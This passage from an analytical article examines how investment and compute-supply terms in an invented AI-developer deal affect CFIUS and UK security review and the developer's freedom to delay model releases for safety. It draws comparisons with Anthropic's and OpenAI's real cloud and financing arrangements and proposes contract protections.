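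In the foreign versions, one government owns all of the investor, and its country is not one of the allies whose investors CFIUS treats more lightly. In the last version, the same foreign company signs only the cloud contract, which includes the 90 days' notice and the launch-day copies.

| Version | Law | Reviewable? | Filing required? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American investor | US | No | No | The investor is not foreign |
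| American investor | UK | Yes | No | The launch-day copy is a right to use an asset, and the investor may have material influence |
| Foreign state-owned investor | US | Yes | No | The observer seat is enough for review, but the investor gets no votes |
| Foreign state-owned investor | UK | Yes | No | Same as for the American investor |
| Foreign, without observer or briefings | US | Probably not | No | None of the three listed rights remains, and the investor probably lacks control |
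| Foreign, without observer or briefings | UK | Yes | No | The launch-day copy, though material influence is harder to show |
| Compute contract without equity | US | Probably not | No | The supplier has made no investment |
| Compute contract without equity | UK | Yes | No | The launch-day copy |

The state-owned investor's observer seat is enough to make the deal a covered investment under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*. The seat takes effect immediately, so CFIUS could review the deal from the start even if it disregarded the shares that the notes will convert into.

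State ownership of the investor doesn't trigger a filing requirement here. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the threshold for that requirement at 25 percent of the votes in the developer, and this investor will have none.

If the developer needed a US licence to export its weights to the investor's country, the parties would have to file, however small the stake. Most exceptions to the licence requirement would not remove the duty to file, and choosing an investor from a friendlier country might not either. In one eCFR example, no licence is needed for the buyer's own country, but the parties must file because a national of another country owns 25 percent of the buyer.

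The parties also could not avoid an early filing by transferring the notes in January and the observer seat in March. Under Treasury guidance from May 2023, quoted in Covington (2023), the filing deadline depends on when the investor receives its ownership interest, even if the rights that go with it come later. A convertible note counts as such an interest, so the parties would have to file at least 30 days before the January transfer.

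**The version without an observer or briefings** is the hardest of the four to classify under US law. The investor will own 8 percent and can terminate the developer's most important supply contract. That seems to fit the regulation's example of a 7 percent shareholder that has control because it can terminate significant contracts.

But the rule, as eCFR reproduces it, concerns power over the termination of significant contracts "by the entity", meaning the developer. An investor that ends its own cloud service is making its own decision. If that counted as control, almost any foreign supplier with a few shares and an ordinary exit clause would control its customer. CFIUS would therefore probably not find control, but a lawyer should raise the point before the parties decide not to file.

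Export controls on the weights could also change this answer. One of the listed rights is a shareholder's involvement in decisions about the "release of critical technologies", and CFIUS could argue that the launch-day promise gives the investor such involvement.

The London team does listed work, but none of the four versions requires notification in the UK because 8 percent is far below the 25 percent threshold. The government could still call in any of them, though it would be much more likely to suspect a security risk with the state-owned company than with the American investor.

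State-owned investors in American developers have so far mostly supplied money. GIC, a Singaporean state investor, co-led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, according to an announcement GIC posted, and Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX also took part. None of the three was among the compute suppliers Anthropic named in that announcement. In the state-owned version of the invented deal, the investor would also supply compute.

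### What each version reaches in safety decisions

The American investor and the state-owned one have the same contractual power over the developer. The observer learns of a proposed safety delay when the directors do, and the briefings may reveal what the next model can do. The launch-day promise affects how the developer releases that model. The right to leave on 90 days' notice can make any decision about training, safeguards or a pause expensive.

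Neither investor can order the developer to train a particular model, release it or remove a safeguard. But each runs its own copies of the developer's models, so it may be able to change the filters on its own cloud unless the contract forbids this. CFIUS could review the state-owned investor but not the American one, which makes sense if the worry is that a foreign government will obtain the technology, but much less sense if it is that a supplier will rush a safety test.

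If the foreign investor gives up the observer and the briefings, it loses its best ways of learning about a decision early. It could still infer a lot from the developer's orders for capacity and leave on 90 days' notice. So the change probably takes the deal outside CFIUS's jurisdiction but removes only a modest part of the investor's influence over safety decisions.

A supplier with a compute contract and no equity has the weakest legal connection to the developer, but its threat to cut off compute may be the most credible. Suppose a cut-off would halve the developer's value. An investor with 8 percent would lose $5 billion on its shares. A supplier without shares would lose only its cloud revenue, and if compute is scarce it could rent the capacity to someone else. The supplier would also have less reason than the investor to press for a fast release, because it wouldn't share in the developer's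 growth.

In all four versions, the launch-day promise could prevent the developer from testing a risky model on a few of its own users first. Defining "launch" as general availability would solve this with little loss to the investor, which would still get the model when ordinary customers do.

### Non-voting shares and stake caps

Anthropic limits its suppliers' influence with non-voting shares and ownership caps. The caps are 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google, according to Zinner.

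Non-voting shares cost the developer money if investors pay less for them. A cap has a less obvious drawback, because any notes that cannot convert into shares remain debt. Suppose the notes in the invented deal converted at the next round's price instead of a fixed one, with a cap of 8 percent. If the developer's value fell to $80 billion, only $6.4 billion of the notes could convert. The investor would then be a large creditor of a weakened developer, which would still owe it the other $3.6 billion.

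Anthropic's remaining notes with Amazon are an example of such a debt. They carry no interest, but Zinner reports that when they fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by "set-off", keeping money it would otherwise owe Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. A developer that relied on those payments to cover its bills could suddenly be short of cash.

Google, like Amazon, can waive its own cap. A stronger cap could be waived only with the consent of directors the investor had no part in choosing. Even a cap that nobody could waive would not affect the 60 percent of capacity in the invented deal.

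### Limits on technical access

The simplest limit is to replace the technical briefings with financial reports and a forecast of the developer's capacity needs. If the investor is foreign, the developer can also exclude the rights that could bring the deal before CFIUS. The US venture capital association's model agreement already defines those rights.

The developer gives up some help in return, because the cloud provider's engineers may need to see how a model runs to make it faster or find a fault. One compromise is to let a few named engineers see the details and bar them from working on the provider's own models for a year. This can fail if the engineers talk to colleagues, and the developer would struggle to prove that they had.

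The limit would also achieve little in the invented deal if the investor still received a copy of every model. The developer would be safer running the models on the investor's machines and keeping control of the weights, though it would need more staff.

Anthropic keeps some control over its sales through the three large clouds by contracting directly with customers. Its prospectus, quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), describes these contracts and a fee to each cloud provider. A direct contract should make it easier for a developer to cut off a customer who misuses a model, and the fee pays for access to that customer. It is unclear from the description who holds the model weights.

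OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft also included limits on consumer hardware and research methods. These limits protected OpenAI's future products more than they restricted Microsoft's use of existing models.

### Longer notice and transition help

A notice period should be at least as long as it takes to find other compute. AMD's first gigawatt for Anthropic was due roughly six to eleven months after the order. By that measure, the 90 days in the invented deal are much too short and twelve months would be reasonable.

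If the same notice period applied to both sides, the developer would owe about $2 billion after deciding to leave, compared with $0.5 billion under the 90-day term. It could ask for a longer notice period for the investor only, but the investor would then probably charge more for the compute.

Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft show how hard a long commitment can be to exit. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end any of the three only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft agreement that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered. This second right is worth copying because it lets a developer avoid paying for undelivered capacity without ending the whole agreement.

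A transition-help term would require the investor to keep the service running at the old price while the developer switches providers, and to help move its data. No published AI compute contract is known to describe this duty in detail. The nearest public example is Elon Musk's promise of a "reasonable off-ramp" for Anthropic, which may not be binding.

A long notice period protects the developer only if the investor has no quicker way to end the contract. If the investor can end it ten days after a missed payment or a disputed breach, it can look for a breach instead of giving twelve months' notice. The developer needs time to fix a breach and a right to continued service while a court or arbitrator decides whether one occurred. It should also check whether the investor can reduce the supply without formally ending the contract.

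### Several suppliers

The developer could divide its 1,000 megawatts equally among four suppliers. Losing one would then do less harm, but the developer would still have to cut its work by a quarter.

To keep 1,000 megawatts running after losing any one of four suppliers, the developer would need about 333 megawatts from each, or 1,333 in total. At the minimum rate in the invented deal, $2 billion a year for 600 megawatts, the spare 333 megawatts would cost about $1.1 billion a year. The developer could use this spare capacity for research if it was willing to stop that research in an emergency. It would also lose volume discounts and have to adapt its software to more kinds of chip.

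Anthropic is the clearest real example. It manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool" across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to the prospectus passage that Rijo quotes. If that works as described, Anthropic can move a job to another supplier's chips when a contract ends.

The protection is weaker if the suppliers depend on the same company. Rijo calculates that up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals rely on Nvidia chips, including deals with different cloud providers. A shortage at Nvidia could therefore delay several suppliers at once. Broadcom similarly leases equipment to Anthropic and is involved in the capacity Anthropic gets with Google.

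Buying from Amazon, Google and Microsoft reduces the damage that any one of them could do to Anthropic by leaving. But suppliers can share the same interests, and none of these three would obviously gain from a slower release.

### A clause for safety delays

A developer could ask its investor to agree in advance that a delay for safety reasons is not a breach and does not forfeit funding. An invented version might have four parts:

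1. The developer may delay, restrict or withdraw a model when its published safety policy requires it.
2. Doing so is not a breach of this contract or a default under any other contract between the parties.
3. Any funding date or sales target that depends on the model moves back by the length of the delay, up to 180 days.
4. The investor may not give notice to end supply during the delay, or for six months afterwards, except for non-payment.

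The fourth part matters most in the invented deal. The investor pays its $10 billion at the start, so it has no later instalment to withhold, but it can end supply without giving a reason. Without the fourth part, the investor could comply with the rest of the clause and still punish a delay by ending supply.

The second part matters more when the developer also owes money, because a breach can raise its borrowing costs, as it does under the Broadcom notes that Rijo describes. The published accounts don't show whether a safety delay could count as a breach of that agreement.

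If the investor trusts the developer, the clause need not cost much. An investor that sees a 10 percent chance of a long delay that would cost it $1 billion should accept the clause for about $100 million, or an extra 0.08 percent of the developer. But the investor may ask for much more if it fears that the developer will describe an ordinary engineering delay as a safety problem. The developer could reduce that fear by letting an independent committee certify the reason for a delay.

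The clause can also fail if the developer weakens its own policy so that nothing requires a delay. Nor does it remove the ordinary costs of waiting, because the developer in the invented deal would still owe $1 billion for compute over a six-month delay and would lose sales.

No published account of Anthropic's exhibits, or of OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, describes a clause like this. A good place to start checking Anthropic's contracts is its financing agreements with Google and Amazon. Zinner reports that Google can defer funding tied to revenue targets, and that Anthropic may request the money until December 2030. Deferral is less severe than forfeiture because the developer can still receive the money after it meets the targets, but the delay could leave it short of cash when it most needs the money.

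Zinner also notes that Anthropic's duty to make up any shortfall in its spending with Google and Amazon has adjustments and exceptions. These could in principle cover a safety delay, so their definitions are worth reading too.

### Warning signs to check for

- **Side letters.** Google's right to consult with Anthropic's management was in one. Ask for every side letter and amendment, and for written confirmation that there are no others.
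- **A deal that only one side discloses.** Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, of which both sides named only four. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which appeared in Akamai's filings but not in the prospectus. Read both companies' filings.
- **Terms that change between drafts.** The minimum that Anthropic owes Google was about $114.5 billion in the filing of 26 October and $121.3 billion in the amended version that Sean described a week later. Use the latest amendment.
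- **Cross-defaults and linked conditions.** Contracts can link funding as well as debts. Google's further financing for Anthropic, for example, depends partly on conditions in compute agreements with third parties. Draw a diagram of which contracts can trigger which others.
- **Rights that revive on default.** An investor may give up its observer seat at a public offering but get it back if the developer misses a payment. If the lender is foreign, this could bring in CFIUS, though the rule that FindLaw reproduces exempts some foreign banks that lend as part of a group, for instance if they cannot act against the borrower without the consent of most of the American lenders. A foreign company that is the developer's only lender would not qualify.
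- **Set-off.** A partner that collects the developer's sales revenue may be able to keep it to repay a debt. Check which payments it can keep, and whether it can do so before the debt is due.
- **Unequal commitments.** Compare how long the developer must pay with how long the supplier must deliver, and check what happens to the minimum spending if the supplier leaves first.
- **Limits that the investor can waive alone.** These may include a stake cap, a promise to remain passive or a ban on hiring the developer's staff. Check whose consent a waiver needs.
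- **Open-ended access.** Look for a right to any information the investor may reasonably request, with no exclusion for technical material.
- **Undefined triggers.** Words such as "launch", "harm" and "breach" can decide whether a developer may run a small trial or keep its chips. Look for a definition, and for who decides whether the event has happened.
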